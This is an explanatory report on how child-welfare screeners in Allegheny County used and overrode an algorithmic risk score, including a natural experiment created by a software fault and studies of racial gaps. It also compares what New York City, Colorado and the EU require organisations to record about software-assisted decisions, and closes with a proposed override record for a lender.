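Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. From August 2016 to December 2017, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. In this respect at least, they used their discretion better than most of the bail judges, who did worse than their algorithm. It is harder to say whether staff also made the decisions fairer to Black families, because the answer depends on which comparison is used.

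### From a phone call to an investigation

Teachers, police officers, relatives and neighbours call to report that a child may be in danger. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect. These discretionary reports make up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

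A screener takes down the details and looks up the family in the county's records, which cover earlier reports, jail, mental-health treatment and much else. After judging the danger to the children, the screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. A supervisor then reads the report and the tool's score and makes the final decision.

The original tool combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each gave a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. Since November 2018 the tool has predicted only removal from the home.

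The software labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" if the removal score was 18 or more. Staff could still decline to investigate, but a supervisor had to approve the decision and document the reason. Staff needed no such approval to investigate a family with a low score.

### When the software showed the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Some database queries had returned zeros in place of facts about a family, so a screener might see a 12 when the correct score was 18. The researchers recalculated the scores with the right data and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most pairs were equal or close. The study covers 11,802 discretionary reports from January 2015, before the tool existed, to December 2017.

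Among families with the same displayed score, staff investigated those whose score was right and those whose score was wrong at different rates, so they were not following the score blindly.

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that the correct score would not have triggered | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
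| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | around 30% |

Families whose correct score called for the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and their tendency to discount those scores was clear only in the top range.

Staff decisions changed after the tool arrived, which suggests that the pattern did not appear simply because staff ignored it. The county still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label. Some false alarms may also have influenced decisions. The 57% in the second row is well above the overall 45%, although these families' correct scores may have been fairly high too.

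The correct score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The results of investigations offer a partial check. Among the families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that staff chose to investigate, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. As with detained defendants, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that staff screened out.

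This fault was also relatively easy to catch because screeners could still look up the facts the software had lost. They might have more trouble noticing when a model has the right facts but gives too much weight to an old arrest.

### The gap between Black and white children

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had decided which children to investigate. They assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool displayed as high risk, would have been investigated. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the decisions staff made.

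The county then gave the researchers a corrected dataset that identified individual children and families with open cases more reliably. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used this dataset to replace both figures.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
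| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still holds. Staff kept the tool from widening the gap, but they did little to narrow the one they already had, which was about 8 points before the tool arrived (the first row) and about 7 afterwards.

The tool alone would also have investigated 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. A fairer comparison would hold that rate constant, as the study of bail judges did. Cheng and colleagues tried every threshold from 10 to 20 in the original data and found a smaller gap for staff than for the tool each time. In the corrected data, a tool that investigated only the mandatory cases would still have a gap of 11.7 points, so the choice of 15 as the threshold doesn't account for the result.

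Splitting the overrides by direction shows that staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child when the tool made the same recommendation. The counts in the original paper imply that when the tool recommended an investigation, staff declined to investigate 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. When it recommended against one, they investigated 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. (The paper misprints one of the underlying percentages, but its totals show the correct figure.) Black children also tended to have higher scores within each range, which may account for part of the difference.

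The overall gap shrank because staff disagreed with the tool so often, in both directions. If they had disagreed at the same rates for both groups, the gap would have been about 5 points in the original data instead of 9. Frequent disagreement narrows a gap like this one even when nobody is correcting a bias, and the gap would disappear if the county tossed a coin for each family.

### What staff said they were doing

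Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Most thought the tool overrated families with a long history of public services and underrated those who could pay for private help. Some also complained that it gave too little weight to the allegation itself. One screener wanted to close a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and visiting the family would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate a low-scoring family because the mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine.

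Five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had affected the report or the records. Other staff said they didn't look at race at all, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

These accounts make it plausible that staff had information the tool lacked. They are weaker evidence about why the gap was smaller, because the researchers showed staff the racial statistics before asking about fairness. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool.

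### Whether a smaller gap means better decisions

An investigation can frighten a family and lead to a child's removal, but it can also bring help or stop serious neglect. The impact ratio is therefore awkward to use, because it depends on which result is treated as favourable. If being left alone is favourable, the ratio for Black children is 0.88 under staff and 0.64 under the tool alone. If an investigation is favourable, white children are the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.86 under staff and 0.74 under the tool alone. A gap in either direction may also reflect a real difference in the danger children face.

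Cheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of the tool alone with that of staff. They counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. The order reversed in the corrected data, where the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

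Staff also dispute the measure. A new report may come from a former partner seeking revenge, and a removal can happen only if the agency gets involved. They said they looked for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, whereas the tool predicts outcomes over the next two years. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county human services department's description of the system it still uses, says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, but the model predicts removal, which officials and a court decide.

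### What changed when the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues compared staff with a fully automated system that the county never intended to use. Rittenhouse's team compared decisions staff made with the tool to decisions staff made without it, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Two of the team's three members built the tool under contract with the county.

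They found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 10.9 percentage points to about 7.6. The gap adjusted for risk score and the details of the report fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3. This adjusted gap fell most among the highest-scoring families, from about 9 points to 3. In most of these cases, an investigation is the default and a supervisor must approve any exception. The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, though the estimate that best controls for other changes is less certain.

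This seems to contradict Stapleton and colleagues, who found a drop of less than one point. The studies cover different years, and one counts reports while the other counts children. The starting point matters most, since the gap was 10.9 points in the data starting in 2010 but 7.8 in the data starting in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the overall gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among the highest-risk families lasted.

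They attribute much of the benefit to a limit on discretion, whereas Cheng and colleagues credit discretion itself. Both can be right, since the tool would probably have produced a larger gap on its own, and staff might have gone on treating high-scoring Black and white families more differently if there had been no default.

Some evidence suggests that decisions improved as well as becoming more equal. The share of reports that staff screened out but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families and from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families. Investigations that substantiated no allegations also became less common for both groups. But among the highest-risk families, more investigations ended without a removal. That is a drawback if the visits did no good, but a benefit if they brought help that made removal unnecessary. All these measures depend on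 later decisions by child-protection staff and courts.

The tool may also have made screeners more consistent. Among 29 screeners with at least 20 reports both before and after its introduction, the racial gap varied much less between them afterwards. Allegheny County DHS's earlier *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found no significant change in consistency, but it covered only 11 screeners and probably had too little data to detect one.

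### Evidence from other agencies

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other change in the county as the cause. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by randomising whether child-protection workers elsewhere could see a similar tool's score. Access to the score reduced child injuries, measured by hospital visits related to maltreatment, by 29% and reduced investigations of Black children.

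The injury result is especially useful because hospital records don't depend on the agency's own view of a family. The racial result is less certain because only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black. It was also concentrated among children with low scores, where workers may have corrected their assumptions after seeing a reassuring score. In Allegheny County, the main change was among children with high scores, where the default applied.

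Workers who had the score also paid closer attention to information that complemented it, which suggests that a score can improve a decision without determining it.

Other workers make less use of their scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said, much like the Allegheny staff, that it relied too much on the past and lacked context. Such explanations may be correct, but a worker can give them for almost any disagreement, so an auditor should ask which fact the score missed.

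### Why discretion may have helped here

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so their explanations are informed guesses. They put most weight on the information available to screeners, who heard the allegation and could open the original records. Screeners also assess a report before they run the tool, which should make it harder for the score to shape their first impression.

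Experience probably mattered too, because staff had already learned to judge reports without a score when the fault occurred. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The question is more pressing now that the tool is ten years old. An agency could test it by having new screeners practise on old files with the scores hidden. Feedback is unlikely to explain the result, because screeners rarely learn what happened to the families they assessed.

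Supervisor approval means a second person reads a high-risk case before the county closes it, but it evidently didn't stop staff from disagreeing with the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff declined to investigate 34% of the cases labelled mandatory. Cheng and colleagues found 21%, using the data that the county later corrected. Screeners and supervisors also discussed doubtful cases across their desks, which may have caught some mistakes but wouldn't necessarily leave a record.

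Like Earnest's menu of refusal reasons, the approval rule creates a record of only one kind of override. The record explains why the county left some high-risk families alone, but not why it sent investigators to low-risk families, who are harmed if a worker is too suspicious of them.

The wrong-score study also depended on saved copies of the faulty scores, which an agency could easily discard. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores, but they couldn't recreate the faulty ones. If the county had replaced the faulty scores when it fixed the software, screeners who had sensibly ignored them would have appeared to be following the corrected scores.

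## What New York City, Colorado and the European Union require to be recorded

Laws now affect which records many employers, lenders and platforms keep of their decisions. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, and Colorado will soon require organisations to explain decisions that software influenced. The European Union has one law on AI systems and another on online services. All four laws require more information about the software than about the people who use it.

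| | What triggers the law | Records about the model | Records about the person | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A hiring or promotion tool that largely displaces human discretion | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex and race | None | An independent auditor tests the tool, and a city department enforces the law |
| Colorado, 2026 law | An output that materially influences a decision about a job, a loan, housing or similar | The tool's role in each adverse decision | Evidence of independent review, if the organisation wants to show that the law doesn't apply | The attorney general |
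| EU, AI Act | A high-risk purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Reviewers' identities, but only for certain biometric systems | National authorities |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Moderation of users' content | Error indicators for automated moderation | Staff numbers, languages and training, at the largest platforms | The European Commission and national regulators |

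### New York City: an audit of the tool

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

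The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares *scoring rates*, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone bring a discrimination claim under another law.

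The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But the recruiter may have time to interview only the top 50. If those are 35 men and 15 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43. The recruiter's cutoff is part of the hiring decision, but the audit doesn't use it.

The audit also omits what recruiters do with the tool's results. At Jobindex, it would not have shown that recruiters improved on the algorithm's list. It would be more misleading at a company where the tool's list is balanced but the recruiters' choices are not, because the company could publish a result that shows no imbalance.

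An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so the published figures may mostly describe other companies' applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* showed that combined figures can hide adverse impact in individual positions.

### Why an employer might say that a person decides

None of these duties apply unless the tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rules. A tool is covered if the employer does one of three things:

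- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 30% and a work sample 30% needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it doesn't need one, even though the same candidates may well get the jobs. Most recruiters probably don't use explicit weights, so their employer can say that the score was one consideration among several. An outsider would find this hard to disprove without a record of how recruiters used the score. Employers have a reason not to keep such a record, because they may discover from it that they needed an audit.

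Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that their recruiters had enough discretion to exempt the tool. The title refers to the difficulty of telling, from outside, whether an employer is exempt or is ignoring its duties.

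For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor.

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) and found that the department relied mainly on complaints, of which it had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Operators at 311, the city's information line, failed to correctly direct three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

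Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law. If an employer decides that its tool isn't covered, it sends no notice, and a rejected candidate has no reason to suspect that a tool was involved. The 17 potential violations are more informative than the two complaints, but the comptroller's auditors worked largely from what companies made public. An inspector would need to compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions to test a claim that a person decides. If recruiters interviewed 48 of the 50 highest-scoring candidates and two of the other 950, the employer would need to explain why the decisions followed the scores so closely.

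### Colorado: the state presumes that a score mattered

Colorado has shifted the burden of proof to the employer. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits the earlier one's mandatory impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. It mainly requires that people be told when software contributed to a decision against them.

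The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about employment, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, and it applies to small companies and nonprofits too (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A tool is covered if its output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

The attorney general's office adopted rules on November 19 that define when a tool materially influences a decision. The most detailed account of the adopted text is *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, by a recruiting consultant (Staney, 2026). Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if the tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer looks at it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption only with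 evidence about the person who decided.

California's new rules, which take effect on the same day, cover a tool only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who meets all three conditions takes the tool outside California's rules, but in Colorado the same recruiter triggers the presumption by looking at the score.

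Colorado's statute exempts a tool used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Software that lists résumés by date of arrival should qualify, but software that lists them by predicted suitability produces a ranking. Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that reduces each résumé to a paragraph gives no score, but if it leaves out a candidate's best job, the recruiter may reject someone who deserved an interview. The exemption could cover that tool even though it strongly influenced the decision.

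### The hiring example in the rules

In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The state still presumes that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

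In the first version, New York City's definition would probably not require an audit unless the manager gave the score more weight than the interview or the work samples. The employer wouldn't have to prove to anyone how much the score counted before using the tool. In Colorado, the employer would have to keep proof that the law doesn't apply or accept that it does.

Staney lists the kinds of evidence that the adopted rules recognise. An employer could keep a record for each kind, though none of these records is conclusive.

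| What the employer shows | A record that could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score | Dated notes on the interview and work samples | The manager may have written the notes to fit the score |
| The manager had the time reasonably necessary | Workload and the time spent on each file | An open file isn't necessarily one that someone is reading |
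| The manager had the authority to conduct an independent review | A written policy | Senior staff may discourage disagreement |
| The manager had expertise in the subject | Training and work history | Experts can defer to software too |
| The employer made a decision inconsistent with the output | Scores stored next to decisions | The override may have been a mistake |

The time requirement could be the hardest to meet. A recruiter who reviews 200 ranked applications in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and many companies bought these tools so that recruiters could work at that pace. Staney notes that recruiting teams have long measured how quickly recruiters decide but not how they decide.

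Even good evidence of a review doesn't prove that the score had little influence. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment could read every résumé but still reproduced most of the AI's bias. They might fail Colorado's tests of time and expertise, but even people who study a file carefully can lean towards the candidate with the higher score without noticing. An employer could test the score's influence more directly by hiding the scores for a random sample of vacancies and checking whether its managers choose differently.

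Counting disagreement as evidence also gives an employer that wants to avoid the law a reason to have a few overrides on file, whether or not they were good decisions. In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the managers who most often overruled a job test hired people who left sooner. Overrides can show that managers feel free to disagree, but an employer that encouraged overrides for legal reasons could end up with worse hires and no less bias.

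An earlier draft, from August, might have led to better evidence. It offered two alternative standards, which are compared in Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, one standard would have let an employer rebut the presumption if the decision maker had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that either standard could require companies to keep evidence of independent human judgment.

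If a manager records a judgment before reading the score, an auditor can see whether the manager changed it afterward, and in which direction. Staney doesn't list this record among the items from the adopted rules, but an employer could still use it to support a claim that the review was independent.

The presumption determines only whether the law covers the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. When a candidate loses a job because of a manager's bias, the employer has a stronger case that the law doesn't apply if the manager clearly acted independently of the software. The candidate may then get neither an explanation nor a review under the law. Employers that accept that their tools are covered have less reason to collect evidence about their managers. Colorado's rules therefore encourage employers to record human judgment mainly as a defence. By contrast, the Earnest settlement requires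 the lender to document every decision in which an underwriter used discretion.

### Human review after a rejection

If a covered tool contributed to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the candidate a disclosure explaining the tool's role. If the candidate asks for more information, the employer must provide it within 15 days. The candidate can also ask for a person to review the decision. The employer then has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review. Staney quotes the rules as saying that AI "may not assist" with the review.

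These periods are long for hiring. A job applicant rejected on March 1 might receive the disclosure on March 31 and ask for a review on April 5. If the 45 days run from the request, the employer has until May 20, and it will probably have filled the job by then. A review is more useful to a loan applicant, because a lender can usually still make the loan.

Candidates may also ask how to correct factual errors in the personal data that the employer used, such as a wrong employment date. The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, so a candidate could not use it to challenge a low rating for "cultural fit".

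The review's value depends on who does it and what they see. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes provisions in the August draft on the reviewer's independence, training and authority to override the original decision. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, read that draft as also requiring access to primary evidence. It expected that companies would have to track and document their reviews (AFSA, 2026).

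A review without AI isn't necessarily a blind re-review, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague rejected the candidate and that the score was low may simply confirm both. An auditor could still use the results. If reviewers reversed 20% of the rejections that men challenged and 5% of those that women challenged, the company would have a reason to examine both the original decisions and the reviews. The auditor would have to allow for differences in who asks for a review, since most rejected candidates probably won't ask for one.

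How long companies must keep these records is less well documented. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* gives three years. That should be long enough to compare the decisions of managers who hire regularly, if the records identify the manager.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups objected to the presumption and to the timetable. In July, before the first draft appeared, the technology association CCIA (2026) argued that treating any "non-de minimis factor" as material set a far lower threshold than California's. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce urged the attorney general to narrow the presumption to match the statute (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

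The Chamber has a point about the text, since the statute covers an output only if it affects the decision, and a manager can see a score and ignore it. But only the employer can know what its manager did. If the state had to prove that a score mattered, an employer that kept no records would be the hardest to hold to account, as in New York City. The rules also accept evidence that the manager did a proper review, so an employer doesn't have to prove that the score had no effect, which would be nearly impossible.

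The complaint about time is stronger. AFSA calculated in September that companies might have two months or less between the final rules and the effective date to find and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and build a system to track their work. The final rules came on November 19, six weeks before the effective date.

Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication, or for staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement or define either term. The Chamber also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. Technology, banking and other groups repeated the request for more time at a public hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer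 Compliance Window*.

By contrast, three consumer groups urged the state to strengthen the rules: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. An EPIC lawyer testified at the same hearing (EPIC). The groups had already commented in July on what "materially influence" should mean (EPIC (2026)).

By then the legislature had removed the duties that would have done most to reveal unequal treatment. A company that fully complies with the new law can explain each rejection to the person concerned and still not know whether its managers reject women more often than men with the same score.

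### The order that suspends enforcement

Colorado can't enforce the law for now. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 version, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), they argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech by making them build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their products. All the parties then asked the court to pause the case while legislators considered a replacement.

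On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted the request in its *Minute Order* (2026). The order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement, including investigations, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one in the same legislative session, so it applies to the new law.

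The order permanently bars the attorney general from pursuing some violations. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, the protected period would run until March 15, so the attorney general could never pursue a violation from January. The law still takes effect on January 1, so a careful employer would start keeping records then. But an employer that waited would face little risk from the state, because only the attorney general can enforce the law and companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation.

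xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. If November 19 counts as that date, the deadline is December 17, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final. xAI may also need new arguments. Its complaint was about a law that required companies to take steps against discrimination, whereas the new one mainly requires them to explain what they did.

### The EU's AI Act: logs and people to oversee the system

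The EU's AI Act depends much less on whether a person makes the final decision. It applies its strictest duties to systems with a purpose it lists as *high-risk*, such as choosing job candidates or assessing creditworthiness. A provider can claim an exemption if its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Most tools that score applicants do this, so they remain high-risk even if a lender's underwriters make the final decision.

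European data protection law has a problem similar to New York's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and as Green argued, an organisation can avoid such a restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract. A court applying that test still has to find out how strongly the lender relied on the score, which requires records of the cases where the lender did not rely on it.

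Three articles of the AI Act deal with records and oversight:

- *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that others can spot risks and monitor how the system works.
- *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output.
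- *Article 26* requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 26 resembles the conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS adopted, except that it doesn't mention the reviewer's intentions. The larger gap is in the logs. For the woman with the former husband's debt, whom the underwriter approved against the model's recommendation, the scoring system's log would probably contain her data, the estimate and the time. The underwriter's approval might be in a separate loan system, and Article 12 doesn't expressly require the log to include the approval or the reason for it. A regulator could reasonably argue that monitoring a scoring system properly requires knowing how often people overrule it, but a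 lender could comply with the words of the article and still be unable to calculate its overrides by group. Six months is also too short to learn whether most borrowers repay.

The Act requires more when an organisation uses software to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border and asylum uses. The log must identify the people who did the checking and record the time of use, the database and the input that produced the match. The Act does not require the same for an underwriter or a recruiter.

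Public bodies and companies that use AI to score people for credit must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe their human oversight. It will show how a lender planned to supervise its model, but an auditor would still need the decisions themselves to see whether the plan worked.

For most systems on the high-risk list, providers check their own compliance before selling the product. National authorities can inspect afterwards, and an organisation that fails in its duties under Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. None of this is in force yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new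 date is August 2, 2028, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The Digital Services Act: error rates for software only

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires online platforms to report at least once a year on their content moderation. If they use automated tools, they must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break these indicators down by language.

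The Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications, training and support. It doesn't require any platform to report an error rate for human moderators. A reader can learn, for example, that a platform has 40 moderators who work in Bulgarian, but not how often they make the right decision.

The results of complaints provide some indirect evidence of mistakes. Platforms must report how many complaints they received about their decisions, how long they typically took to respond and how often they reversed a decision. If a platform removed 100,000 posts, received complaints about 5,000 and restored 2,000, then at least 2% of the removals were mistakes, assuming the platform was right to restore those posts. The true rate could be much higher, because many people don't complain. People who reported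 a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, but most users who see a harmful post never report it. Article 15 doesn't require platforms to separate reversals of human decisions from reversals of automated ones.

A fair comparison of people and software would need both to judge the same random sample of posts, with a careful second review of each post. Platforms presumably do something like this already to estimate their software's error rate, since they need correct answers to compare the software's decisions with.

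The Act also created a public database of individual moderation decisions. When a platform removes, demotes or otherwise restricts a post, or suspends an account, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms other than small companies must send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. Each entry records the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the kind of content and the relevant dates. It also records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

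That last field is the closest these laws come to a public record of how people and software shared a decision, but it leaves out most of what an auditor needs. "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who spent ten minutes on a post that software had flagged, or one who approved 500 recommendations in an hour. The entry doesn't show what the software recommended, so nobody can tell whether the moderator agreed with it. It also doesn't identify the moderator, even by a code number, or record how many people reviewed the post.

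The platforms fill in the entries themselves, and the quality varies. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's entries had the most inconsistencies. A researcher who compared platforms by their share of automated decisions could therefore be measuring differences in how the platforms fill in the form.

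The database also contains only restrictions. If software flags a post by a famous footballer and a reviewer clears it, there is no entry. Nor is there one for the delay if the post stays up for a day while it waits for review. Most of what the Oversight Board wanted to know about cross-check would be missing. So would TikTok's heating, since promoting one video doesn't count as restricting another. An auditor could use the database to study which posts a platform's moderators took down, but would have to ask the platform for the ones they decided to leave up.

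## A record and a testing plan for one lender

None of these laws would require the invented lender to keep the records it needs to explain its decisions. It received 10,000 applications, half from each of two groups, and its underwriters overrode the model 1,150 times. The model's recommendations passed the four-fifths test, but the final decisions failed it. Nobody can tell from the totals whether the underwriters held group B to a higher standard, asked group A for more documents or saw different kinds of applicants. One record per application and five tests would help an auditor tell these explanations apart.

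### What to record for every application

The lender should keep the same record for every application, including those where the underwriter agreed with the model and those that no underwriter opened. Here is how the record might look for the woman whose former husband owed most of her debt.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version, output and threshold | Version 3; 9% risk of default; threshold 8%; refuse |
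| What the reviewer saw, and when | Score and recommendation at 10:14; no warning flag |
| First view, before seeing the score | Approve, entered at 10:12 |
| Documents requested and received | Divorce settlement, requested March 3, received March 5 |
| Decision and price | Approve, at the standard rate |
| Reason | Debt not applicant's own; see settlement |
| Reviewer and time spent | Reviewer 14; 11 minutes |
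| Escalation | None |
| Outcome | Up to date after 24 months |

Software can fill in most of this. The underwriter enters only the first view, the decision and the reason.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a similar record for doctors who receive AI recommendations. They work for a health-care company and have not yet published tests of their framework, but their five causes of overrides would make a good starting point for a lender's reason codes:

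- *Context:* the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, such as who really owes a debt.
- *Judgment:* the reviewer has the same facts and reaches a different conclusion.
- *Workflow:* the reviewer agrees but lacks the time or tools to act on the recommendation.
- *Protocol:* a rule of the organisation outranks the model.
- *Capability:* the reviewer lacks the skill or confidence to follow the recommendation.

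Few underwriters would choose the last one from a menu. Singh and colleagues would infer it from patterns, such as an underwriter who refuses nearly every self-employed applicant the model accepts. This matters when the lender trains its next model, which could learn from those overrides to refuse self-employed applicants. In Singh and colleagues' example, 35 of 50 doctors override a sound recommendation because they are unsure how to carry it out, and a system that learns naively from overrides stops making that recommendation.

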